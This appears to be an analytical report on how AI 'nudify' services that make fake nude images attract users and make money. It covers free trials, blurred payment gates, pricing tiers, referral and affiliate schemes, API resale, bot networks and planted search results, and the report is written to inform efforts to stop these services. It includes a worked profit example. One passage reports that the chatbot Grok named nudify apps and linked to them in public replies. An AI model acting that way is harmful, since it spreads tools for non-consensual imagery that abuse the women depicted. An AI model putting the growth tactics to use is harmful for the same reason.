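# How AI misuse services grow and make money, and whether payment companies, app stores and AI providers can stop them

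## What is an AI misuse service, and what makes one grow?

An AI misuse service is a product that sells to people with no technical skill and is either used mainly for AI-enabled abuse or run by an owner who knowingly tolerates that use. Most of these services look like any other small online business. They run as websites, phone apps or chat bots, offer new users something free, and take cards or cryptocurrency. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the research organisation the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found 181 websites that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, with about 40 million unique visitors a month between them. In 2023 the network-analysis firm Graphika had counted 34 providers of such tools and 24 million visitors in a single month. The two lists differ too much to yield a growth rate, but both show that the tools were already widely used.

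Three kinds of service matter here. The first is the nudify service, a website, app or chat bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image or video. A teenager can upload a classmate's picture from social media and have the fake within a minute. These fakes are non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images, real or synthetic, that somebody makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported such incidents, with at least 600 victims, according to figures that *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) collected from earlier reports.

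A spam service sells unwanted posts, reviews, messages or whole web pages written in bulk by a language model, often along with the accounts that publish them. A customer might type in a product name and receive two hundred articles built to rank in search results. Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika study of how nudify services promote themselves, found that promoters had done something similar, using a general AI platform to mass-produce "ready to rank" articles that linked to those services. The study also found a network of Facebook pages that ran adverts for four different nudify services, which suggested a for-hire operation.

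Fraud-as-a-service means selling or renting ready-made tools, data or labour to people who use them to commit fraud. A monthly subscription might include a copy of a bank's login page, persuasive messages in the target's language, and a cloned voice for the follow-up call. The subscriber chooses the victims, and the seller never speaks to them.

The mechanics that follow come from nudify services, because that is where researchers have clicked through the pricing pages and counted the referral links.

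### What "as a service" changes

Before these services existed, someone who wanted a fake nude of a particular person needed either the skill to make it or a willing helper, and helpers were scarce. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 posts from June to November 2025 in a 4chan community devoted to such images. They counted 17,702 requests for somebody to make an image, of which 62 got one in reply. People could learn to make the images themselves, but it was slow. Of 172 named users who posted images, 71 had started in some other role, and 40 of those 71 had first exchanged messages with members who teach. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the unanswered requests push people towards either those teachers or commercial apps.

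An AI misuse service lets people do things they lack the skill to do themselves. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) compares nudification services to malware-as-a-service, in which people who cannot write a virus rent one. Services can also be much cheaper than commissioned work. A follow-up article, *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), reports an average price of $87.50 for a commissioned video on a now-closed forum, compared with $0.64 for an image on the nudify sites. A video takes more work than a still image, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, which is more than a hundredfold.

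For sellers, serving one more customer now costs almost nothing. A forum artist's time is limited, but a website can run the same model for every visitor. One site in the Gibson study advertises more than 100,000 users a day, though this is its own figure. Five of the 20 sites also offered white-label resale, in which a customer pays for access to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program use another's service) and can run it under a different brand. Buyers can therefore become sellers without knowing how to build models.

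The words "knowingly tolerates" in the definition matter because many of these products call themselves photo editors or face-swap tools. A rule against misuse is poor evidence that the owner objects to it if nobody enforces the rule. Gibson and colleagues found that 10 of the 20 sites they studied had terms requiring the consent of the person in the photo, but none of the 20 checked for it.

### One user's path

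ISD found that a little over half of visits to the ten busiest sites came directly, a quarter came from unpaid search results and 16% came from links on other websites. Articles ranking the "best" tools appeared on the first page of results in all three search engines that ISD tried.

Visitors can start using these services with little effort. Ten of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined let visitors browse without an account until they tried to generate or buy something, and four never required a login before generating. Where an account was necessary, twelve accepted a Google sign-in, so registering took a couple of clicks. Only two of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the United Kingdom verified that the visitor was an adult.

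The service then offers a free trial, usually through a freemium quota, which is a small number of free uses before the user has to pay. ISD puts the quota at one to five images. Eight of the 20 sites in the Gibson study would undress a photo for free, and all eight blurred the result or put a large watermark across it. This is a payment gate, which locks a feature, an unblurred result or further use until the user pays. It works on users who have already chosen a target, uploaded a photo and seen a spoiled version of the image they wanted.

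Images are cheap, at an average of 31 cents each on the lowest paid tier. Part of that money covers the computing for later visitors' free images, and part goes to whoever referred the paying user.

The last step is promotion. When the credits run out, the user can buy more or earn some. Five of the 20 sites offered every user a referral reward (free credit for bringing in a new user), and eight ran an affiliate programme, which pays promoters a share of the revenue from the customers they send. ISD found TikTok accounts whose owners said they received free credits for each promotional video. The next person who looks for such a service finds these posts and links, and the process repeats.

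### Three growth loops

A growth loop is a cycle in which each group of users produces the money, content or invitations that bring in the next group. The path above contains three such loops, and they depend on different things, so the way to stop one depends on what drives it.

In the most familiar growth loop, a service spends its revenue on adverts, some of the people who sign up through them pay, and the service spends that money on more adverts. One nudify service got about 90% of its traffic from thousands of explicit adverts on Meta's platforms, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), from the trade publication Indicator, counted more than 25,000 such adverts on Meta during 2025.

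For the largest services, though, advertising looks like a minor source of visits. Display adverts accounted for 2.7% of visits to ISD's ten busiest sites, and social media for another 3.6%. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* offers an explanation: the most popular services tend to get their users through adult websites and content creators, and seem to have a steady stream of repeat customers. Those customers come back directly, so shares of all visits understate the channels that first brought them. The figures are therefore consistent with adverts mattering most to services that are not yet well known, but they do not prove it.

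Affiliates are part of the same loop, but the seller pays them a commission only after a customer has paid, whereas adverts cost money even if nobody buys.

Some services also grow by giving users credits for recruiting other users. Medeiros and colleagues searched six Reddit forums about sexual AI content and found 3,683 submissions that mentioned a commercial nudify app. Two thirds of them included a referral link. One post about an undressing bot drew another 380 replies with referral links. Each promoter posted links only 2.4 times on average, so the reach came from many people posting a little. These figures describe people who already discuss such apps in public, who are surely more eager to recruit than the ordinary customer. Some recruiting also brings the service new accounts but hardly any new customers, as in one thread where users clicked each other's links to collect the credits.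 That may be why another app in the same data gave its reward only when the friend bought something.

In the remaining loop, the images themselves advertise the tool. People who make abusive images often want to show them off, and Gibson and colleagues describe in their 2025 article how the sites exploit this with branded watermarks and with referral links under the pictures. Seven of their 20 sites charged for removing the watermark, so users who don't pay for removal spread the site's branding. Patane saw a newer version on X, where users replied to altered pictures of women by asking Grok, X's chatbot, which app had made them, and Grok named services and linked to them. Patane could not tell whether the people asking were customers or promoters. This advertising is free for the seller, but when a picture shows a real person who never agreed to it, that person is abused again each time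 it is shared.

### How far invitations can carry a service

The viral coefficient, K, is the average number of new users each user brings in. It equals the average number of invitations a user sends times the share that people accept. If the average user sends six invitations and people accept one in twenty, K is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3.

When K is below 1, the invitations fade out, but they still enlarge every batch of users that arrives by other means. Call the direct sign-ups N and the eventual total T. All T users together bring in K × T others, and everyone who did not sign up directly came through one of those invitations. So T = N + KT, which gives

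T = N ÷ (1 − K).

If N is 1,000 and K is 0.3, the rounds are 1,000, 300, 90, 27 and so on, for a total of about 1,429. The total rises slowly with K at first and then steeply, from 1.25 times N when K is 0.2 to 2 times N at 0.5 and 10 times N at 0.9. When K is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and each round is at least as large as the one before until willing people run short.

Few products spread that fast. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts and Peretti, 2007), which uses R for the same quantity, reported 0.041 for a laundry detergent campaign, 0.58 for a gun-control petition and 0.769 for a hurricane appeal. It advised companies to buy a large first audience rather than hope for an epidemic, because sharing then multiplies the audience they paid for. A longer version with the same title (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016) added seven online adverts with rates between 0.51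 and 0.97.

The longer version's round-by-round counts show where the formula is too simple. The petition's first 22,582 people brought in 10,698 more, a rate of 0.47, and those brought in 6,979, a rate of 0.65. For the detergent, the rate rose from 0.04 to 0.14. People who came through a friend passed the message on more readily than people on a mailing list, so a single K averages over users who behave differently.

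Neither Gibson and colleagues nor ISD measured K for a nudify service. Credits could raise it by giving users a reason to invite others, which the detergent campaign lacked. But many customers will not want their friends to know they use the service, which could lower K and is perhaps why so much of the recruiting happens among strangers on forums.

### A worked example

The following sums are illustrative and describe no real company. They use published values as a check wherever those exist.

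| Input | Value in the example | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Free images per sign-up | 3 | 1 to 5 (ISD) |
| Cost of making one image | $0.01 | none; assumed |
| Share of sign-ups who pay | 2% | none; assumed |
| Price | $20 for 60 images, or $0.33 each | mean $0.31, range $0.06 to $1.00 (Gibson and colleagues) |
| Affiliate's share | 40% | 25% to 50% (Gibson and colleagues) |
| Payment costs | 10% | none; assumed |
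| K | 0, then 0.3 | none for nudify services; assumed |

If 1,000 people sign up and 20 of them pay, the service brings in $400. Affiliates take $160, and payment costs are $40. The paying users' 1,200 images cost $12 to make, and the 3,000 free images cost $30. That leaves $158 before fixed costs such as staff and software development.

Each paying user contributes $9.40 after commission, payment costs and computing. The free images for 1,000 sign-ups cost $30, so the service breaks even if a little over three of those users, or about 0.32%, pay.

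At a K of 0.3, the 1,000 direct sign-ups become about 1,429 and the $158 becomes about $226. Referral rewards of three credits for each of the 429 invited users would cost about $13. If the service owes affiliates no commission on invited users, it also keeps about $69, which brings the total to roughly $281 after referral rewards.

The result depends far more on the assumed cost of an image than on the published figures. At Gibson and colleagues' mean price of 31 cents, the pack of 60 costs $18.60 and the profit per 1,000 sign-ups drops from $158 to $144. With the $20 pack, varying the commission across the published range gives a profit of $118 to $218. If an image costs ten cents to make instead of one, the same 1,000 sign-ups lose $220, and 7.5% of them must pay for the service to break even. Generous free trials therefore make sense only while computing is very cheap. The example leaves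 out repeat purchases, which would help the seller a good deal because a returning customer needs no second free trial.

A service whose users invite others can outbid, for adverts, a service whose users do not. Without affiliates, 1,000 sign-ups leave the service $318, so it can spend up to about 32 cents on adverts per sign-up before it loses money. With K at 0.3, each sign-up from an advert leads to another 0.43 on average through invitations, which raises the limit to about 45 cents.

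### What a service needs from others

None of this works without other companies. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sort the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images into eleven categories, from training data to payment. For a seller, the practical list is shorter:

- a model, often an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's control
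- computing power to run it
- hosting, including the networks that deliver and protect websites
- sign-in, usually through an account the user already has
- advertising, on social media or in search
- an app store, if the service is a phone app
- payment, by card, wallet or cryptocurrency

The model may be the easiest of these to get. By 2023, app developers were already using open-source models for free (Fortune, 2023). Other supplies come from a few large firms. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify sites for Indicator and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. Google sign-in was available on 53. ISD found that 104 of its 181 sites used Cloudflare.

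A chokepoint is a supplier that many abusive services depend on and cannot easily replace. A heavily used supplier is not necessarily a chokepoint, since a site that loses its host may find another within days. ISD saw no sign that these firms know what they are supplying.

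## How do free quotas and paid upgrades turn visitors into customers?

The owner of a nudify site has to pay for hosting and computing before any visitor buys anything, and so needs some free users to become customers. The most detailed record of how the sites try to do this comes from Gibson and colleagues, who examined 20 of them in July 2024.

### How the researchers studied the sites

The researchers collected the names of nudifying websites from non-governmental organisations and from "top nudifying apps" articles found through Google, and stopped when further searching turned up nothing new. They found 24 websites, but four went offline before the final round of data collection, which left 20.

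They then used the application walkthrough, a technique in which a researcher goes through a product screen by screen, as a new user would, and notes what each screen offers and requires. On each site, they started at the landing page, went through the features and prices, and ended by trying to delete an account. Two researchers went through the first ten sites separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them did the other ten alone.

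Gibson and colleagues uploaded no photos because they thought it wrong to give these operators a picture of any real person, even a stock photo or a picture of themselves. They also bought no subscriptions. Their findings therefore describe what the sites advertise. When a site promised an undressed image behind a blur, the researchers could not tell whether the image existed.

### What visitors get for free

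Fourteen of the 20 sites offered something free. Eight gave away blurred or watermarked nudes, four would change the clothes of the person in a photo, and two would generate an image without any photo. In their follow-up article, Gibson and colleagues also mention that some users could watch adverts instead of paying.

Later studies describe free images as close to standard. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, found that ten leading sites all used broadly the same model, offering a few free images and then requiring credits or coins. ISD calls the small free quota a "universal hook". CBS News found that one large service made the first image free and charged between $2 and $40 after that.

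Free trials may have become more common since 2024, or Offlimits's sample may overstate how common they are. Offlimits took its ten sites from the top of pages that rank such tools, and heavily promoted sites may be the ones that can best afford to give images away.

### Three ways to charge

Nineteen of the 20 sites in the Gibson study sold automated images, and their subscriptions followed three designs.

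| Design | Sites | What a higher price buys | Average price per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features rise by tier | 8 | More features, often including undressing itself, and faster, better images | $0.34 |
| Credits get cheaper by tier | 7 | More images and a bigger discount on extra credits, with much the same features | $0.30 |
| One price for everything | 4 | No higher tier; about $16 a month | $0.35 |

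The designs differ in what a customer still lacks after paying. Their average prices per image are so close, and the groups so small, that price hardly distinguishes them.

When higher tiers unlock more features, the cheapest plan may lack the one the visitor came for. One site let users change the clothes in an image for free but locked undressing until the third tier, so someone who bought the entry plan still couldn't make a fake nude. It also kept its watermark on every image below that tier.

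Credits that get cheaper at higher tiers suit returning customers. Every plan includes roughly the same features, so the reason to spend more is a lower price on the next batch of credits. On sites with a single price, the average price buys about 45 images a month.

On the twentieth site, customers instead paid an "expert" to use AI tools on each photo. The price was $20 an image, and higher for more sexual content.

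Shorter waits were the most common paid upgrade across the 20 sites. Ten sites sold a better place in the queue and eight sold faster processing. Seven sold higher image quality, and seven removed the watermark only for customers on the top plan. Nine could place the person in the photo in a sexual scene, and some options of this kind required payment.

Four sites charged users to save past images, and two charged to delete them. Someone who has made a fake nude of a colleague has good reason to want the evidence gone, particularly in the United Kingdom, where creating such an image of an adult without consent has been an offence since February 2026. Paying may not achieve much, though. Gibson and colleagues found no information about what happens to the photos users upload, and only one of the 17 sites where they could open an account let them delete the account.

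### What a customer actually pays

Gibson and colleagues published two average prices that do not match. Their conference paper gives a mean of $0.31 per image on the cheapest paid plan of the 19 automated sites. Their follow-up article gives $0.64, with no explanation of how they calculated it.

Neither the choice of plans nor the one excluded site explains why the article's figure differs from the paper's 31 cents. Averaging over all plans instead of the cheapest ones, with the three designs weighted by their number of sites, gives about $0.33. Adding the site that charges $20 for human work raises the mean of all 20 sites to about $1.30, which is too high. The article may rest on an earlier round of data or a different mix of products. The 31-cent figure is the better one to use because the paper states which sites and plans it covers. However, the paper is inconsistent about the lowest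 price. The text gives six cents, while a caption describes a plan with 900 images for $15, which is less than two cents each.

Both averages understate what it costs to get one image, because most sites sell packs and monthly plans. The cheapest plans in the Gibson study cost between $1 and $30 a month. ISD found a similar pattern in 2026:

- 10 to 50 cents an image when customers pay by credit
- $9.99 to $49.99 for a typical bundle of credits
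- $9.99 to $19.99 for a monthly subscription

Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, also found prices as low as 10 cents an image.

If the smallest pack costs $9.99 and each image works out to 31 cents, a customer who wants one picture of one person has to buy about 32. Nobody has studied what customers do with the other 31 or so, but they can make pictures of other people at no extra cost, and that seems a likely way for one target to become several.

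The other figure in the comparison, the average of $87.50 that people paid for a commissioned deepfake, comes from *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of what was then the largest open forum for sexual deepfakes. The average rests on only 58 public posts, with prices from $1 to $1,500, because buyers and sellers mostly agreed prices in private. The deepfakes were videos, usually of celebrities, and a forum moderator warned buyers that they could not get quality for $10 to $50. The study describes a market in two tiers, with apps serving the cheap, quick one. Part of the apparent fall in price therefore comes from comparing different products.

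In the Gibson study, a still image cost $20 when a person did the work with AI tools and an average of 31 cents when software did it alone, about 65 times less. The ratio is rough because the first price comes from one site and the second from 19.

Some nudify sites are also faster, delivering the image in about 15 seconds, whereas a paid request on the forum waited a median of 16 hours for its first reply. The customer never has to tell another person whose photo it is.

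### Why sellers can afford free images

ISD found that these tools typically run on free, general-purpose image models such as Stable Diffusion, so the main cost of one more image is computing.

The sites' prices give a rough upper limit on that cost. The plan with 900 images for $15 brings in 1.7 cents an image, and ISD found a pack of 500 credits for $9.99, or two cents a credit. An image must cost those sellers less than that unless they rely on customers leaving much of their allowance unused.

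Estimating the cost from processing time gives a similar answer. If a rented graphics processor costs $2 an hour (an assumed price) and takes 15 seconds per image, it makes 240 images an hour at a little under one cent each. Three free images then cost the seller about 2.5 cents, less than a tenth of what one paid image brings in.

The queue probably makes free images even cheaper to produce. If paying customers go first, the site can process free requests when its machines would otherwise be idle. A site that rents machines by the hour pays for that idle time anyway. Making free users wait then saves money and gives them a reason to upgrade.

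### Why sellers blur the picture instead of refusing

In effect, the 12 sites without free undressing required payment before accepting a photo. The other eight required it only after the upload, when the visitor had already seen something that looked like a result.

A flat refusal would leave the visitor wondering whether the tool works, while a spoiled image appears to offer some proof that it does. Visitors have reason to doubt it, because the seller is anonymous and a buyer can hardly complain to anyone. Indicator found one advertised site that seemed to be impersonating a larger and better-known nudify service. The spoiled image also makes the purchase small and specific, because the visitor is paying to see one picture of one person immediately. This account of the buyer's thinking is plausible, but no researcher has tested it on users of these sites.

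A blur hides the body, so a visitor who does not pay leaves with very little. A watermark mainly stops the picture from passing as genuine. The user can still look at it and send it to others, and the mark advertises the site. Removing the watermark is therefore worth most to customers who want other people to believe the image, which may be why sites reserved removal for their most expensive plan.

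The abuse of the person in the photo can be complete before anyone pays. A watermarked trial image is already non-consensual intimate imagery, and a classmate who receives it may not care about the watermark. The free images are no less harmful if few users go on to buy.

A payment requirement can also restrict access, as when X limited Grok's image tools to paying users in January 2026 after a public backlash. Nudify sites use one to make sales, giving visitors a free sample before asking them to pay.

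### Late sign-up and missing checks

Each extra screen gives a visitor a chance to leave, and the sites in the Gibson study postponed most steps that could wait. Many asked visitors to register late in the process, and three provided login details or a key only after purchase.

Seven sites displayed an age prompt on arrival, two at login or registration, and five when the user started to generate an image or buy the feature. Six had no prompt. Five of the sites that displayed a prompt after arrival had already shown nudity to every visitor. Every prompt was only a button to click.

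Little had changed by April 2026. British law had required robust age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025, but among the sites that ISD could reach from the United Kingdom, 61 had only a button to click and 100 had no age check at all. In the CBS News report, the researcher Kolina Koltai clicked "accept" on a large service and got in immediately. Internet Matters notes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the company behind one such site in November 2025.

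Only seven of the ten sites whose terms required consent also mentioned it before the user generated an image. Gibson and colleagues write that real verification might involve identity documents from the person depicted, human review of every upload and repeated biometric matching. Adult platforms already use all three in some form for their performers.

A working consent check would turn away every customer who lacks the consent of the person pictured. On sites that advertise undressing "your girlfriend" or a crush, that is probably most customers. Many of these sites would have hardly anything left to sell, a much greater loss than the sales they lose to an age check.

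### The same devices in 2019 and 2020

Free trials of this kind are older than the current websites. CNN (2019) reported that DeepNude, a desktop program that went on sale in June 2019, had a free version that put a large watermark on each image and a paid version for $50. The paid version still stamped "FAKE" in a corner. By 2024, seven of the Gibson sites were selling unmarked images.

DeepNude's owners withdrew it after five days, but copies of the software spread. A bot launched on the messaging platform Telegram in July 2019 probably ran on one of them. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) studied it for the security company Sensity in *Automating Image Abuse*. Users sent the bot a photo and got back a fake nude. DeepNude had needed a computer with a graphics processor to run well, but the bot did its processing on external servers, so users needed only a phone.

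The bot was free, and the report mentions no limit on free images. Users could buy "premium coins" to remove the watermark and skip the queue, at 12 coins for 100 roubles (about $1.50). If one coin covered one image, the price was about 12 cents, within the range ISD found on websites six years later. Automation brought the big fall in price, and the price per image does not seem to have dropped much since.

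By the end of July 2020, the bot's users had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women. Its main channel had about 37,000 members in January 2020 and grew by roughly a quarter over the next six months, while the number of images in one of its sharing channels rose from 4,940 to 24,168. Images may have grown faster than membership because people who already had free access kept making more, or because new users never joined the main channel.

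Not all sellers at the time treated free access as necessary. Ajder and colleagues found more than 380 pages about explicit deepfakes on the Russian social network VK. Many of these pages promoted similar bots, most of which gave no free access. The report does not compare how many paying users the bots with and without free access attracted.

Telegram bots seem to have begun offering less for free since then. Many of the bots ISD examined allowed a limited number of free attempts, then charged about $1 or more for an image or video.

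### Has anyone measured the effect?

Nobody has published a measurement of what share of a nudify service's free users go on to pay. Gibson and colleagues, ISD, Offlimits, and Ajder and colleagues all studied the services from outside, so they could see prices and blurred images but not sales records. How well free quotas and paid upgrades work can therefore only be inferred from indirect evidence.

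DeepNude's figures cover an earlier step, from visiting the site to downloading the tool. According to Ajder and colleagues, the site had more than 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads before it closed, which is about one download for every five visits or visitors. These downloads came during a burst of press coverage, and the count does not separate the free version from the paid one. The figures suggest that curious people will readily try such a tool, but they don't show whether people will pay for it.

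Revenue gives a rough idea of how many users pay. ISD cites an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, into apps on Google's and Apple's stores that could undress women in photos. Together the apps had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, or about 17 cents a download. If the average buyer spent $10, about 1.7% of downloads led to a paying customer. If the average was $20, about 0.8% did.

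Both shares fall between the 0.32% at which the service in the worked example breaks even and the 2% assumed there, although an app also owes the store a commission, which raises its break-even rate. A list with that many downloads must include general photo editors whose users wanted something else, so the rate among people looking for a nudify tool could be much higher.

Medeiros and colleagues tracked promotional mentions of the most-discussed nudify apps on Reddit. Mentions of one app dropped suddenly after its owner changed the terms of service in October 2025 to let the company end its rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. Most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. The timing fits the idea that free use keeps people engaged, but this is only one app, and the people posting were promoters as well as users.

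Sellers can see how many trial users pay, and many keep offering trials, which is perhaps the best evidence that trials make money. Still, six of the 20 sites in the Gibson study gave nothing away, and a small operator may copy a competitor's pricing page without testing it. ISD also looked closely at 28 sites and found signs of at least 12 operators with several domains each, so eight sites with the same blurred trial may reflect far fewer than eight separate judgments that the trial is profitable.

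## How do referrals, affiliates and advertising bring in the next users?

Free trials make money only if new people keep trying them. Besides buying adverts, nudify sites reward people with credits, cash or access to the model itself for bringing in users. The table shows four such recruitment methods and how many of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues walked through in 2024 advertised each one.

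| Device | Who brings in the users | What they get | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral reward | Any user | Two or three credits for each new account | 5 |
| Referral requirement | Any user who wants to continue | A feature or further use | None described |
| Affiliate programme | Selected promoters | 25% to 50% of the revenue from customers they send | 8 |
| White-label resale | Another seller | Use of the model through an API, for $20 to $299 | 5 |

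### Credits for inviting others

The five sites with referral rewards gave the inviter credits as soon as the invited person opened an account. The credits worked at the inviter's existing paid tier, so a customer on a watermark-free plan would presumably get images without watermarks.

At the average price of 31 cents an image, two or three credits are worth 62 to 93 cents to the user. If an image costs one cent to make, as in the worked example, the credits cost the seller two or three cents, and the newcomer's free trial costs about the same again. The service in that example could afford roughly 32 cents of advertising per sign-up, so credits are much cheaper than adverts as long as the new accounts belong to people who might pay.

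Many referrals probably don't bring in new users. Medeiros and colleagues saw Reddit users clicking one another's referral links for credits. These users already knew about the apps, so the sellers were giving away images without reaching anyone new.

ISD found sites that rewarded users for each share on social media, and a Telegram bot that offered money for bringing in others, so any user could become a small affiliate. The TikTok users who said they earned credits for each promotional video had a similar arrangement, in which the seller rewarded them for posting whether or not anyone signed up. TikTok sent only 3,812 visits to the ten busiest sites in three months, out of 5.8 million from all social media. These figures may understate the videos' effect, because some viewers may have typed the tool's name into a browser or search engine instead, and the credits may have come from smaller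 services outside the top ten.

### Invitations as a condition of use

A service can require referrals instead of only rewarding them. A user who has run out of free images or wants a particular feature must first bring in one or more people.

ISD and Gibson and colleagues both describe nudify services that reward referrals, but neither describes one that requires them. Neither team generated any images, so they could have missed a requirement that appears only after the first image. Still, the evidence that services reward referrals is far better than the evidence that they require them.

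Sellers have a good reason to reward invitations rather than require them. A strict requirement turns away customers who are ready to pay. Someone making fake nudes of a colleague would have to tell other people about the tool, and most such customers would surely rather spend $10. A seller could require invitations only from users who never pay, but an ordinary reward has nearly the same effect, since inviting people may be the only way for a teenager without a bank card to get more images.

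### Commissions for promoters

Of the eight sites with affiliate programmes, one paid 25% of revenue, two paid 30%, two paid 40%, one paid 50% and two did not disclose their rate. Three of the eight said they paid in cryptocurrency. Gibson and colleagues could not see all the terms because the programmes accepted only selected promoters.

Estimates of how common these programmes are depend on how researchers look for them. ISD scanned the site maps of its 181 sites and found dedicated affiliate or referral pages on 12 (under 7%), compared with 40% of the Gibson sample. Site-map scans miss programmes that sites mention only in their footers or policy pages, and ISD found several of those too. The Gibson figure is probably too high, because many of its sites came from "top" lists, which affiliates have a financial reason to write.

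One affiliate programme claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of revenue, with weekly payments in a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar. Patane found what appears to be the same claim and could not verify it, and the programme has an incentive to exaggerate the figure to attract promoters. If the claim is true, customers referred by affiliates have spent at least $6.5 million on that service.

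The commission rewards promoters with large audiences. In the worked example, a 40% commission on a $20 pack earns the promoter $8 per buyer. If 2% of sign-ups buy, the promoter earns an average of 16 cents per sign-up, so someone with a few hundred followers would earn very little.

Nudify apps can reach new users through adult performers who already have large audiences. 404 Media's *Pornhub's Nonconsensual 'Nudify' Ad* describes a sponsored video by a performer with almost two million subscribers, in which she and another performer use a well-known nudify app on each other. The video made the app look like a game between consenting adults, although students had used it to make fake nudes of minors in Spain and New Jersey. It included a promotional code for five free images, and advertisers typically use such codes to count the customers each promoter brings in. The video had more than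 two million views when the reporter saw it, while a similar one by a lesser-known performer had 26,000. Pornhub disabled the more popular video after the reporter asked about it. The performer did not respond to the reporter, so it is unclear whether she earned a flat fee or a share of sales.

Commissions also shift risk from the seller to the affiliate, as they have long done for sellers who advertise through spam email. If a platform bans an account for promoting a nudify site, the affiliate loses the account but the site keeps its customers. The seller can also blame affiliates for any spam. An affiliate program takes little technical work to run. ISD found one nudify site tracking its affiliates with an off-the-shelf platform that serves ordinary online shops.

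### Selling the model to other sellers

The five sites that offered resale charged an average of $92 for API access. The most expensive, at $299 a month, included explicit permission to resell, an account manager and a marketing plan, much like a franchise. One of the five let buyers put their own watermark on the images. Two sites could produce several images at once, which helps a reseller with many customers.

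A reseller chooses a brand, buys adverts and may recruit its own affiliates. The original site collects a monthly fee without having to find the new customers. In the worked example, a $20 pack leaves the reseller $10 after commission and payment costs, so 30 packs a month would cover even the $299 fee, provided the fee includes enough images.

Nobody has counted the resellers. Gibson and colleagues saw the offers but bought none. Some buyers may want an API only to make images in bulk for themselves. The researchers warn that the original site cannot control how a reseller markets the tool, and that a chain of resellers could hide who is behind it.

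Resale also makes the market harder for outsiders to understand, because two sites with identical features might belong to one owner or to separate owners who rent the same model. Closing a single owner's business removes all of its sites. If the owners are separate, closing one shop leaves the others open, but losing the supplier could stop them all at once.

### Images that carry the seller's name

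Watermarked fakes can advertise a service only if abusers want them seen, and many do. ISD collected 109,972 posts about synthetic intimate images from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and early March 2026, and read the 4chan discussions closely. Users there called the image makers "wizards", and some makers said they did it for the approval. Other users posted fakes publicly to humiliate the woman shown or make sure she knew about them.

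*'Nudify' apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) describes a seller's advert on X that suggested customers could make a nude image of someone and then send it to that person.

A watermark advertises the service that made the image, but users who want a fake to look real have reason to pay for an image without one. One 4chan user wanted to pass off a fake as a real leak in a woman's group chat, and a visible brand name would have shown that it was fake. Users who want admiration, or who want the victim to know that the picture is a deliberate insult, can leave the watermark on.

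The link between showing off and commercial growth is limited, because the people ISD observed showing off often did not use commercial services. On 4chan and Telegram, most links led to open-source tools and guides. A fake made on someone's own computer carries no seller's watermark to advertise a service. Links to commercial sites were more common on X, where people also asked Grok to alter photos in public replies.

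Nobody has measured how many customers first learned of a service from a fake that someone else made with it. If a viewer reads the address in the watermark and types it in, web analytics will record a direct visit, without showing that the image prompted it.

### Bot accounts and planted search results

Much of the promotion on X comes from accounts that don't look like real users. Patane identified about 45,000 very likely automated or inauthentic accounts that posted more than 74,000 messages for one prominent nudify service between April 2025 and February 2026. The messages followed 16 templates, and each one praised a new tool as astonishing, linked to it and ended with three hashtags. The ten busiest accounts in one week had blank or generic profile pictures and almost no followers. Five of them followed the service's own account and reposted its content, which suggests a connection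 but does not prove that the service ran the network.

ISD counted more than 7,000 links to a single tool from 3,674 accounts between November 2025 and April 2026, and many of the accounts posted identical text at the same moment. Both sets of messages call the tool "insane" and may well come from the same campaign, so adding the two counts could count some posts twice. In both sets, accounts posted no more than about twice on average, so the campaign loses very little if X suspends one of them.

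The posts Patane examined drew almost no likes or replies, but people may see such posts because of where they appear. ISD found spam-like messages in the comments under pictures from adult accounts, where the audience is already looking at women's bodies, and in one case under pictures of a visibly underage girl. A small number of posts probably reached far more people. In ISD's sample from X, promotional posts with video averaged 891 engagements, compared with 21 for text alone, and the most successful drew more than 33,500.

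Promoters also target search results. Between August and October 2025, Patane found Google results that led to promotional documents on the websites of dozens of universities and government agencies, including Harvard Business School. Promoters, probably affiliates, had planted the documents there, very likely because search engines treat such addresses as trustworthy. Patane traced mass-produced articles to 54 publicly visible chats on an AI platform, and 22 of those chats promoted the same service as the X network.

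YouTube sent more visitors to the largest sites than any other social platform, about 1.8 million in three months. X sent 1.3 million and Reddit 691,000. Patane found 25 YouTube channels offering discount codes for undressing tools or showing viewers how to install modified apps. Murphy reported in 2023 that one nudify app had already paid for sponsored content on YouTube, and that links advertising such apps on social media had increased by more than 2,400% since the start of that year.

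### Where visits to the biggest sites come from

ISD used estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb to trace 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Source | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
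| Display adverts | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Analytics companies use "referrals" to mean links from other websites, not credits for inviting friends. The category covers adult sites, affiliates' pages, articles ranking the best tools and any other site with a link. However, a referral link that a user posts on Reddit counts as social media.

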